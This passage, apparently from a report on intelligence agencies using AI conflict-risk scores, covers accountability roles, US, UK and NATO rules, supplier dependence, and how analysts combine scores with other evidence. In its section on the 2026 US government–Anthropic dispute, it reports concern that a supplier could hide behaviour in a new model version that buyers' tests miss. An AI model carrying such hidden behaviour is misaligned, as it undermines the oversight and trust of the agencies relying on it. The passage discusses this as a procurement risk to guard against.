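That approval covers only part of what can go wrong, so an agency that uses a risk score needs named people to answer for four things: the data and model, the approval of each use, the analytic judgement, and the decision that a minister or commander takes on it. Answering for something means having to explain it to a superior, an inspector or a parliament, and correct it if it was wrong. It doesn't always mean taking the blame. In the example of 200 countries, three alerts in four were false, so an official who passes on a false alert may have done nothing wrong.

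Suppose the score for a quiet country jumps from 3% to 30%. A desk officer drafts a warning, the head of assessment signs it, the minister orders embassy families flown home, and the country stays quiet. If the score jumped because a news supplier had changed its list of outlets, whoever runs the data feeds answers for it. If the agency had tested the score only on African countries and this one is in Central Asia, the official who approved the use has to explain that decision. If the desk officer left three reassuring embassy reports out of the warning, the desk officer answers for the omission. And if the flights made sense only above a 50% risk, the minister answers for ordering them at 30%, even if everyone else did their work properly.

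### Who may change what

In the table below, the supplier builds the model, and integrators fit it into the agency's computers and working habits. The score owner is the named official who answers for whether a risk score is fit for its approved use.

| Role | Must know | May change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the model works, its training data and its test results | The model, after giving notice | Honest test results and the promises in the contract |
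| Integrator | The data feeds, the installed version and how analysts use the score | Feeds, settings and display | The system running as tested |
| Score owner | The error rates for each approved use | Approved uses and the alert threshold; may suspend the score | The score's fitness for its approved use |
| Analyst | What the score covers, where it is weak and what other intelligence shows | How much weight the score gets, including none | The reasoning in the draft |
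| Head of assessment | How far the judgement depends on the score | The judgement, before it goes out | The finished assessment |
| Minister or commander | The probability, the confidence rating and the cost of each response | The response | The decision |

A supplier's duties extend only as far as its contract, so one of the agency's own officials must also answer for the data and model. The lead integrator is the natural choice. The score owner has to judge whether the integrator's work is good enough, so this should be a different person, preferably one who didn't argue for buying the system. The score owner also needs the power to suspend the score, since the role would have little effect without it.

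The limits in the third column protect the other people in the table. An analyst who disagrees with a score can reject it in the assessment but shouldn't be able to edit the stored number, because testers would then be measuring a mixture of the model's forecasts and the analyst's. A minister can ask for a second opinion or disregard the assessment, but shouldn't be able to have the alert threshold lowered in the week before a vote on sending troops. That would make it easier to overstate a threat, as Chilcot found ministers had done over Iraq.

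### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, to advance an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The directive later received a technical amendment to reflect Trump's orders, including those ending diversity programmes, but it still contains the clauses on responsibility.

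The directive requires the head of each agency to appoint a chief AI officer with the authority to speak for the agency on AI and enough insight into what it builds, buys and uses. This officer oversees every system until the agency retires it, which is too broad a job for the officer to also be the score owner for each system. The CIA alone had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One. The intelligence community as a whole also has a chief AI officer, who is accountable for carrying out the directive but not for the quality of any particular score.

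Each agency must also have a process for approving an AI system for a given use, and again for any reuse. So officials who approved a score for deciding which countries get more attention would have to consider it again before analysts cited it in a minister's briefing.

Another clause requires agencies to have a process for establishing who answers for outputs that are unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased, and for responding to them. They must tell users how to report problems and correct performance that falls outside what they expected. This is harder to apply to a probability than to a mistranslation. A forecast of 25% risk isn't inaccurate just because the year was peaceful. An agency therefore has to define in advance what counts as a fault, for example a score that moves ten points when none of its inputs has changed, or a year in which far fewer conflicts follow the alerts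 than the stated probabilities implied.

Under the clause that matters most to analysts, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that they derive from AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with and be able to review, challenge and, when appropriate, reject or replace its findings. Other clauses cover labelling, audits and a register of models.

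This clause rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't specify which person answers for what. "Personnel" includes both a junior analyst and the head of an agency, and "outcomes" could include a war that nobody at the agency could have prevented. If an agency copies the clause into its own rules without adding a table of roles, it makes everyone responsible, and each person can reasonably assume that the responsibility falls mostly on someone else.

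The directive also exempts AI that anyone can use free of charge from everything except a requirement for a common framework on managing risk, provided that the agency uses it lawfully, on the public's terms and without modifying it. Several conflict forecasts are free and public, so an analyst who copies a figure from one into a draft may never trigger the approval process that a bought system has to pass. The analytic standards still apply to the draft, but the figure has no score owner. An agency can close this gap by requiring someone to agree to own any outside score before it goes into an assessment.

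### British and NATO rules

In Britain, the organisation that produces an assessment stays responsible for it, whatever tools its analysts used. The Common Analytical Standards place duties on the people and organisations that write assessments, with no exception for judgements that began with a machine. This makes it clearer who answers for the judgement than the American wording does, because a minister can see which organisation issued the paper. The standards are less help in deciding who answers for the model, which a second department may have bought and a third may maintain.

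Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a separate directive on military AI in 2024. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes it as a promising early step but reports a critic's complaint that it sets out a process, prohibits nothing and lacks meaningful human control. The complaint mainly concerns civilian deaths. For a warning score, an agency mostly needs such a directive to set out a good process.

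In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including responsibility and accountability. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), an earlier draft of the same article, argues that allies can't meet these principles if they treat everyone involved in creating a system as one group. The responsibility and accountability principle requires human responsibility but doesn't specify which human is responsible, so each ally still has to write its own table of who answers for what.

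### The moral crumple zone

When six people share responsibility, each can point to somebody else. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that the blame then tends to fall on the person closest to the failure, even if that person had little control over it. Elish called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person takes the blame, and the technology and its makers escape it. One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, who had had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

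A warning analyst could easily end up in the same position. The analyst's name is on the draft, even though the analyst didn't choose the indicators or set the threshold, and may have an hour to respond to an alert. The right to reject a score can make things worse, because an analyst who doesn't reject it appears to have endorsed it. Rejecting an alert is also riskier for the analyst than accepting one. Accepting a false alert usually wastes some colleagues' time, but an analyst who rejects an alert a week before a coup may have to explain that to an inquiry. If agencies punish the second mistake much more severely than the first, few analysts will use their right to reject.

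The best reply is to match responsibility to control, as the third column of the table is meant to do. An analyst can answer for ignoring embassy reports, but not for a fault in a data feed that only the integrator could see. Naming a score owner doesn't relieve the analyst of responsibility for what they could have checked, because two people can each be fully responsible for their own part of a failure. But a table can't stop a minister under pressure from blaming the desk officer, so the agency also needs records, made at the time, of what each person knew and could change.

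### The neglected integrators

Another reply, from a draft by Müller and colleagues, is that discussions of responsibility usually leave out the integrators, who work between developers and users. They include project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. The draft observes that after a failure, people commonly blame either the developers for "design faults" or the users for "user error". Developers may know little about politics or war, and users may know little about software. Integrators have to understand both well enough to spot when an analyst is reading a number in a way the developers never intended, and hardly anyone notices them when they do this well.

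Müller and colleagues illustrate the point with failures in which the technology worked. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent military operation in Yemen in a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption was sound, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, and nobody was responsible for asking whether an ordinary phone was suitable for such a conversation. A risk score could go wrong in a similar way if, for example, a dashboard displayed last month's figure without a date and a minister's office mistook it for today's.

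The article is about AI that helps leaders decide whether to go to war. Its advice is hard to check because nobody can find out what would have happened if a government had not gone to war. A risk score for a defined event, place and period is easier to check, as long as nobody acts on it, so an integrator working on warning has a clearer measure of success. Much of the article's argument still applies to warning, though it rests on historical examples and a hypothetical case, and it does not test its recommendations inside an intelligence agency.

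They are most persuasive on why integrators often can't do the job properly. Integrators usually rank far below the people who use the system, and staff who depend on powerful users may keep their worries to themselves. Users can overrule integrators and dismiss those who are outside consultants. There are too few senior users for integrators to run the usual trials, which compare two versions of a screen on large groups. Universities offer almost no training for the work. Integrators who add too many checks may also drive users to the free public version of the same tool, which has no checks.

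Naming an integrator in the table without changing any of this would create a new crumple zone. The lead integrator should therefore be able to stop a faulty feed without asking permission, and should have direct access to the score owner. If the score owner overrules a technical objection, both the objection and the reason for overruling it should go on file. Müller and colleagues also want integrators to be involved before anyone builds or chooses a model, while the agency can still decide not to use one.

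### Answering for a model that nobody can inspect

Even with a good integrator, an analyst may have to use a score that nobody can fully explain. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) reviewed 131 texts in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*. They accept that people can explain the outputs of older systems that follow written rules, and so take responsibility for them, but people can't follow how neural networks, the technology behind language models, reach an output. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a report for the US government that called for analysts to trust their tools enough to stand by an assessment when powerful people disagree.

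However, analysts have always relied on sources whose minds they couldn't inspect. An agent in a foreign ministry may be lying or mistaken, so the analyst judges the reports by the agent's past accuracy and access to the facts. By the same reasoning, an analyst can use an opaque model if it has a good record. This works for a monthly forecast with hundreds of past results, but much less well for a forecast of new wars in countries that have been at peace, where the record may consist of a dozen events. An analyst can also ask a human source how they know something, whereas a language model's answer to that question may not describe how it produced its forecast.

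An analyst can therefore fairly answer for how they used an opaque score, but not for the number itself. Blanchard and Taddeo report that other researchers think analysts need three abilities: making productive use of a model's output, recognising the limits of its data and methods, and finding other sources to cover its blind spots. The analyst also needs enough time. If the agency bought the system so that one analyst could watch forty countries, and that analyst has ten minutes for each alert, the agency's managers should answer for what the analyst misses.

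Blanchard and Taddeo recommend that agencies favour interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. In the logistic regression described earlier, an analyst can see that a war next door has doubled a country's risk and can ask whether that war is really likely to spread. The simple regression in Nemkova's test suggests that agencies may not lose much accuracy this way, though newer language models might do better. Agencies could sensibly require an interpretable model wherever a score can reach a minister, unless an opaque one has clearly done better on the same cases. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that the extra testing and auditing of opaque systems could use up the time that AI saves, but they think outside specialists could do much of it.

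### In-house, bought and shared systems

How much of a system anyone can inspect also depends on where it comes from. An agency that holds a model's weights can keep running the same version, and one that also holds the training data can check it for leakage and gaps in coverage.

| Source of the system | Access to weights and training data | Who can change it | How the agency could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
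| Built in-house | Full, unless it relies on a bought model | The agency | Key staff leave or funding ends |
| Bought, with a copy in the agency's systems | A working copy, but rarely the training data | The supplier, by delivering a new version | The contract ends or the government bans the supplier |
| Bought, and run by the supplier | Usually neither | The supplier, at any time | The supplier or the government cuts access |
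| Shared by an ally | Depends on the agreement | The ally | The ally stops sharing |

An in-house system gives the score owner the most control, but small teams build such systems, and if one person resigns, there may be nobody left who understands the code. Many systems that agencies call in-house also contain a bought language model. Müller and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf language models come with practically no documentation, so the buyer has to work out and record how they behave. Buyers can usually make only small adjustments, which may not remove a bias in the underlying model. A model may also reflect the assumptions or interests of the country where its developer is based. This matters to a European foreign ministry that uses an American model to assess a crisis in which the United States is taking part.

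ODNI wants American agencies to share AI with foreign partners where policy allows. But if a model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A score based partly on one very sensitive source could therefore become too secret to show to an ally, or to the desk officer who knows the country best. When an American agency expects to change an AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must give at least 30 days' notice through its chief AI officer. The directive gives foreign partners no right to such notice, so an ally has to negotiate it.

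Shared scores can also create false agreement. If Britain and Australia each cite an American score in their assessments, a reader of both may think the two countries reached the same conclusion independently. Each assessment should therefore identify the model behind a shared score, so that readers count it only once.

### The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude language models, shows how quickly an agency can lose a supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous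 warfare, in which machines kill with little or no human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile company that might disable it or change its behaviour during an operation.

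Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

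On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

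The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the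 company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts also assessed the technical risk differently, which matters to anyone buying an opaque model. The California judge relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and can't see what the Pentagon types into it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing certain functions. Bloomberg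 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges in that majority called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

A supplier can't change a delivered copy, but it trains the next version and could hide something in it that the buyer's tests miss. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good reason to suspect Anthropic of planning this. The government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than other black-box models, so an agency that switches to a competitor still has to test each new version.

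Scoring the risk of war abroad fell within the permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and outside the disputed limits, but a warning team that relied on Claude would still have lost access to it. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately, the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to do the same. In each case the customer's own government cut off access, and a contract with the supplier can't prevent that. A score owner also could not have known whether the ban would last. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still not entirely aligned on the company.

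Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April that the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and was looking to use several suppliers, according to Defense One. Using several suppliers makes it easier to find a replacement model but doesn't show that the replacement works. The agency would still have to repeat the running-in period, and 180 days is too short for that if the forecasts cover twelve months. An agency should therefore run a second model alongside the first from the beginning, either from a different supplier or built in-house, and store its scores without using them. If the agency loses the main model, the score owner can use those stored scores to decide which uses the second model is good enough for.

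## Turning a risk score into a written assessment

A minister needs to know what analysts think is likely to happen abroad, how confident they are and what would change their minds, but an alert supplies only a risk score that has crossed a threshold. To turn the alert into an assessment, an agency has to triage it, check what moved the score, look for independent evidence, get the analyst's own estimate, reconcile that estimate with the score, choose the wording, review the draft and release it.

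Suppose country X has been at peace for a decade, and its risk score for new conflict in the next twelve months rises from 6% to 25%, triggering an alert.

### From the alert to the evidence

In triage, a duty officer decides how much work to put into an alert. The officer checks whether the agency has approved the score for countries like X, whether a colleague is already writing about the same danger, and whether a pending decision, such as a state visit, makes a warning urgent. The officer then closes the alert, sets a date for another look or asks for an assessment. About three in four alerts are false, so the officer will close many of them and should record the reason each time, because nobody is likely to look at a closed alert again until something goes wrong. If X stays above the threshold next month, the officer should add the new alert to the existing file, because desk officers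 who receive the same warning as new every month will soon stop reading it.

The integrator then finds out why the score changed. For a logistic regression, this means multiplying the change in each indicator since last month by its weight. For an opaque model, a technique such as SHAP can estimate how much each input contributed to a particular score. A language model's written reasons for its score are unreliable, so the integrator should ask it the same question several times, then remove individual articles to see which ones affect the score.

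In country X, most of the rise might come from a jump in news articles about unrest in the army. The army may be restless, or the news supplier may have added an outlet that covers barracks life in detail. If the supplier has added an outlet, the integrator corrects the feed, the score falls back to about 6%, and the case is closed.

If the rise is real, the desk officer looks for evidence that the model could not have used, such as embassy cables, intercepted messages or satellite images of barracks. Before looking, the officer should write down what they would expect to find if conflict were coming and if it were not. Soldiers on the streets of the capital can mean a coup or a parade, and an officer who has just received an alert is more likely to think of the coup. Paying closer attention also increases the number of alarming reports. An agency that asks three embassies about unrest in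 X will receive more reports of unrest than it did last month, even if nothing in X has changed.

### Writing the human estimate first

The desk officer should write down a probability before seeing the score, mainly to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one meets. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes, as an illustration rather than an experimental result, leaders who first read an AI-based report of an imminent attack and still feel threatened after human analysts have suggested a lower risk. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) cites studies of office workers who used AI tools. Some did better, but others did worse, and many let the tool's judgement replace their own. Writing down a number first helps protect the officer against this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's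 output without checking it properly.

Separate estimates are also more useful to the agency. If the officer writes 5% and the score is 25%, the gap shows that one of the two estimates may leave something out. An officer who sees the score first might write 20%, and nobody would know whether the officer really agreed with it. Testers would also lose the comparison between analysts and model that began in the running-in period.

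Analysts who record their own estimate before seeing the score can anchor on that estimate, just as they can on the score, and may defend it out of pride. Hughes and colleagues point to decades of research in many fields showing that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions, but an analyst who writes 5% and then refuses to revise it doesn't get that benefit. Analysts should therefore have to either revise their estimate after seeing the score or explain why they didn't.

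It's also hard to keep the score secret, because an officer who suddenly gets a request for an estimate on country X can infer that X has triggered an alert. The simplest solution is for each desk officer to record a probability once a month for every country they cover, so that an estimate from before the alert always exists. In an emergency, when there is no time for a fresh estimate, the agency can use the latest monthly one.

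### Combining the score with other evidence

Suppose an embassy cable reports that the army of X has cancelled leave and moved fuel to its northern barracks. To combine this with the score, the analyst converts the 25% into odds. A 25% chance means one chance of conflict for every three of no conflict, or odds of 1 to 3. The analyst then judges how much likelier such a report would be if conflict were coming:

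likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if conflict is coming / chance of the evidence if it is not

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If armies cancel leave and move fuel before 60% of new conflicts, but also in 20% of comparable periods that stay quiet, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1/3 by 3 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. Under the invented costs used earlier, X's risk justified only cheap precautions before this evidence, but at 50%, stationing an evacuation force nearby breaks even.

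The calculation assumes that the cable is independent of the score. If the embassy took its information from the same newspaper stories that had already raised the score, the cable adds nothing and the answer stays at 25%. The table shows how much the answer depends on the source of the evidence.

| Evidence added to a score of 25% | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An independent cable about the army | 3 | 50% |
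| A cable that partly repeats news the model used | 1.5 | 33% |
| A cable that only repeats that news | 1 | 25% |
| Three cables that repeat that news, wrongly counted as independent | 27 | 90% |
| A thorough search for troop movements that finds none | 0.56 | 16% |

The last row assumes that satellites would have spotted troop movements before half of all new conflicts and in a tenth of quiet periods. Finding none is then weak evidence of peace, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9. This ratio applies only if someone looked and had a clear view, so the score stays the same if cloud covered the barracks all month.

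Nobody has reliable data on what armies do before wars, so the ratio of 3 is a judgement. A ratio of 2 would give 40%, and a ratio of 5 would give 63%. The arithmetic is still worth doing because the analyst has to state how strong the evidence is, and a reviewer can then disagree with a particular number. But the analyst should carry forward the range, not just the 50%.

### Double counting and circular reporting

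Analysts have always had to avoid counting the same information twice, since one source may speak to three embassies. Double counting is harder to spot with a risk score, because the score does not look like a news report even when it is based mostly on news reports. ConflictForecast, for example, relies heavily on BBC Monitoring, so an analyst who reads BBC Monitoring every morning and then cites ConflictForecast as confirmation is largely counting the same reporting twice.

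The analyst needs to estimate how much more likely the cable would be before a conflict than otherwise, among countries that the model already scores at about 25%. This requires a list of what the model used and tracing the cable back to whoever first saw the soldiers. Commercial data is harder to trace because suppliers repackage one another's material. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 sets the American rules for citing public and commercial information. According to a guide by Pangea Research, when the supplier is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is stored and any changes made to it.

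Circular reporting is a version of the same fault in which an agency's own warning comes back to it looking like new evidence. An alert on X leads the agency to ask an ally about X. The ally's diplomats start asking questions in the capital, a journalist writes that foreign governments are worried about stability, the model processes the article, and the score rises to 35% even though nothing has happened in X. Hughes and colleagues describe a related loop, in which a biased model steers the collection of similarly biased data and then becomes more confident in its predictions. An agency can limit the damage by using the score from the day of the first alert in the assessment, and by rerunning later scores without articles that mention foreign concern. It should also tell allies when a question came from an alert, so that they don't pass the alert back as their own finding.

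### Reconciling, wording and release

The desk officer should not combine their own estimate with the risk score as if the two were based on separate evidence. Suppose both put the chance of a new conflict at 25%, and 2% of countries see one each year. If both are based on the same news, the combined estimate is still 25%. If they are based on completely separate evidence, each raises the odds about sixteenfold from the 2% base rate, and the combined estimate is 84%. Real cases should usually be much nearer 25%, because officers and models draw on many of the same newspapers.

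When the two estimates differ, the officer has to look for the reason. Suppose the officer read the cable and wrote 20% without seeing the score, while the score and the cable together give 50%. The officer may know that the unrest was about unpaid wages and that the government paid them last week, after the model's data ended. That is a good reason for an override, a recorded decision by an analyst to reject or change what the system produced. A feeling that X is a quiet country is a much worse reason, because the model already accounts for X's peaceful history. If nobody can explain the gap, a figure in between, such as 35%, is defensible as long as the officer notes the disagreement in the assessment.

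On the British Probability Yardstick, 35% is "unlikely". A minister could dismiss a risk described that way, although it is more than seventeen times the average. The wording therefore needs to convey the change in risk as well as its level, for example: "It is unlikely that fighting will kill more than 25 people in X in the next twelve months, but the risk is far above normal and has risen sharply since the summer." The officer would add a confidence rating, probably low, because the judgement depends on one cable and a score that nobody has fully explained. The draft also has to keep to the event that the model forecasts. If the minister is worried about a bloodless coup, the officer has to make clear that a score for battle deaths doesn't cover it.

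A reviewer who took no part in the drafting then checks whether any of the sources share an origin and whether the main judgement still holds without the risk score. If it does not hold, the head of assessment should know this before signing. The released version should carry an expiry date and the name of someone who will tell readers if the supplier corrects the data.

Turning a risk score into a full assessment takes time. An article in The Cipher Brief arguing for reform of analytic tradecraft cites the view of Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, that an assessment is useless if it arrives too late. If a decision can't wait, the agency can send a short notice within hours that describes the alert as uncorroborated, and follow it with the full assessment. The notice should go only to people who have agreed to receive unfinished work, because other readers would give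 it too much weight when judging everything that follows.

### How senior British officials reacted to AI

In a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, Hughes and colleagues tried to find out whether leaders would accept an assessment of this kind. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the team, which worked with CETaS, reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a simulated threat to an election. The assessments they received drew on invented results from a fictional but technically plausible system for classifying material.

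The officials questioned the AI-based findings much more closely than officials usually question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from secret or public sources that people could understand. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They thought its findings were useful for starting an investigation or deciding where to collect more information, but insufficient on their own for high-stakes action.

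The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A few asked how the designers had trained and tested the system and how it had performed in the past. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it, and one participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. The officials considered the technical expert in the room essential.

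Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend writing assessments in layers. The main text should make sense to a reader with no technical training, with details of the system's performance available on request, for example in an annex. They also propose short, optional expert briefings just before important meetings, and formal accreditation of AI systems used in assessment. They warn that leaders may not follow technical material, citing evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister.

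The Common Analytical Standards require comprehensive coverage. Hughes and colleagues urge caution, but they also argue that an agency will breach this standard if it declines to use AI that has been shown to find things other methods miss. One participant feared that ignoring such tools could lead to an intelligence failure.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials want to ask than of how they would act. It involved a single group of 16 who knew that researchers were watching them, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. No second group saw the same findings without the AI label, so it is unclear how much of the suspicion was about AI and how much was about thin evidence. The results also transfer imperfectly to early warning. Investigators can check how a system has classified election material because the material already exists. A risk score is a forecast, and officials who trust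 AI to detect events have no particular reason to trust it to predict them. The officials' demand for corroboration also protects them only if the sources are independent, since three cables repeating one newspaper story would technically have met it.

The officials met in January 2024, when language models were much worse at forecasting than they are now. Hughes and colleagues expected leaders to demand less assurance as AI became familiar, so attitudes may already have changed. That would not weaken the case for corroboration, which rests on how few new conflicts there are to test forecasts against.

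The study recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issue guidance on standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and on when to tell readers that AI was used. The Common Analytical Standards of 2025 did not provide this guidance, and they don't mention machine-generated scores. The United States has more detailed disclosure rules, and the two main ones came after the study.

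### What a single confidence rating loses

Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to simplify technical information as it moves towards the minister. The analyst starts with details such as error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origin of the model and its training data. The analyst reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historical consistency, and then combines them into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps the analyst choose the probability phrase and write the confidence statement.

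This matches what British assessment already does with human sources, and ministers have little use for a table of error rates. But the step from many measures to two loses information that the analyst needs. Take two systems that each watch 200 countries, four of which will see a new conflict. The first has the recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 5% used earlier. The second catches only one conflict in four but raises fewer false alerts, so that both make 10.6 errors a year on average:

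| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts missed | 0.8 | 3 |
| False alerts | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Risk in a flagged country | 25% | 12% |
| Risk in an unflagged country | 0.4% | 1.6% |

If both systems perform the same way every year, they have the same accuracy and consistency, and so receive the same rating. Yet an alert from the first indicates twice the risk that an alert from the second does, and an unflagged country is nearly four times as risky under the second as under the first.

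The rating also omits where the model's data came from, because it covers only accuracy and consistency. An analyst who receives only the rating can't tell whether the cable about X repeats the model's sources, and so can't know whether the answer is 25% or 50%. A consistent record can also mislead, because a model that did well for five years may already be getting worse. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found machine-learning models deteriorating over time in 91% of cases.

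Using one rating for both the probability and the confidence statement creates another problem. If a model is weak, the analyst should move the estimate only a little from the base rate and also have less confidence in the result, but one rating isn't enough to decide how far to do each. The scheme is reasonable for the last step, when the analyst reports to the minister. Until then, the analyst should keep the model's precision figure for similar countries and the list of its sources.

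### When readers should know that AI played a part

Participants in the British study generally agreed that most finished assessments need only state that AI was used. Even that may be unnecessary when AI's role was small, such as helping an analyst check a source, and Hughes and colleagues don't think every use needs a label. One interviewee warned that a detailed description of a tool could lead ministers to give it too much weight. But readers need to know about AI's role if an error in its output could invalidate the assessment. Hughes and colleagues leave the exact threshold to official guidance.

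A workable rule is that an assessment should disclose a risk score and its effect if removing the score would change the main judgement, the probability phrase or the confidence rating. It should also disclose a score that only prompted the work. Otherwise, a minister who suddenly receives a paper on a quiet country may assume that the agency has a new secret source, when it only has an alert from the warning system.

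The American threshold comes from ODNI's AI directive, which requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when intelligence data are "produced or substantially influenced" by the intelligence community's AI, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Under a strict reading, a score that moved an estimate from 20% to 35% would qualify, but one that only prompted a desk officer to reread some cables would not. The secrecy exceptions are understandable, but they could cover many of the cases in which a minister most needs to know. An agency that can't name the model can usually still disclose that it used one. The directive's exemption for free public AI tools applies here too, so an agency need not label a figure that an analyst copied from a public conflict forecast.

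Standard 206-01 partly fills that gap. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024 to replace a non-public 2017 version. It covers both classification models and generative AI. MeriTalk reports that it applies to all-source products as well as those that use only open sources, and that agencies are to share as little unevaluated open-source data as possible. A dashboard that sends raw scores to a minister's office is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

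Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the citation has to give readers enough information to judge the tool's reliability. A model's output can change with its version, prompt or settings, so the citation should include these, along with known error rates. The standard also requires a source descriptor, a short account of what affects a source's quality. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence tools, reproduces the standard's example for generative AI. The example names a platform and quotes the prompt, which asked for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Readers can see how the analyst obtained the text, but the example doesn't help them judge whether the text is reliable.

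A more useful descriptor for country X would be: "Conflict model A, version 4.2, was run on 2 November 2026 with data to 31 October. It gives a 25% chance of a new conflict with more than 25 battle deaths within twelve months. In testing, about one in four alerts was followed by such a conflict. The model relies mostly on news from one supplier and does not forecast coups." A reader can judge from this how far to trust the score and which other sources might duplicate it.

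Standard 206-01 was written for public and commercial information, so a score that also draws on secret reporting may fall partly outside it. The parent directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells agencies to refer new kinds of source that don't fit the usual citation fields to the responsible authority, which can consider a new standard. The rule on keeping records also needs adapting. Agencies must preserve a fast-changing source that shaped a product's conclusions for at least a year after the product's release. A twelve-month forecast ends at about that time, so an agency that kept the source only for the minimum period could delete the evidence just as reviewers became able to check the forecast. Agencies should also check that they have the current text of these rules, because ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list that includes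 all of them, carries a notice that the policies are under review.

### Whether AI-assisted work can meet the American analytic standards

An assessment that cites a risk score must still meet the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. A score can help an analyst meet some of these standards much more than others.

| Tradecraft standard | What a risk score contributes | What the analyst has to add |
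|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources and methods | Test results and a list of data | Whether the results hold for this country |
| Explain uncertainty | A probability | A confidence level and the reasons for it |
| Separate information, assumptions and judgements | Very little, because the score blends them | The facts behind the score and the assumptions in the model |
| Analyse alternatives | Nothing | Other explanations for the rise |
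| Show relevance to the reader | A defined event and period | What it means for the reader's decision |
| Argue clearly and logically | Weights, if people can interpret the model | The argument |
| Explain changes in judgement | The size of the change | The reason for it |
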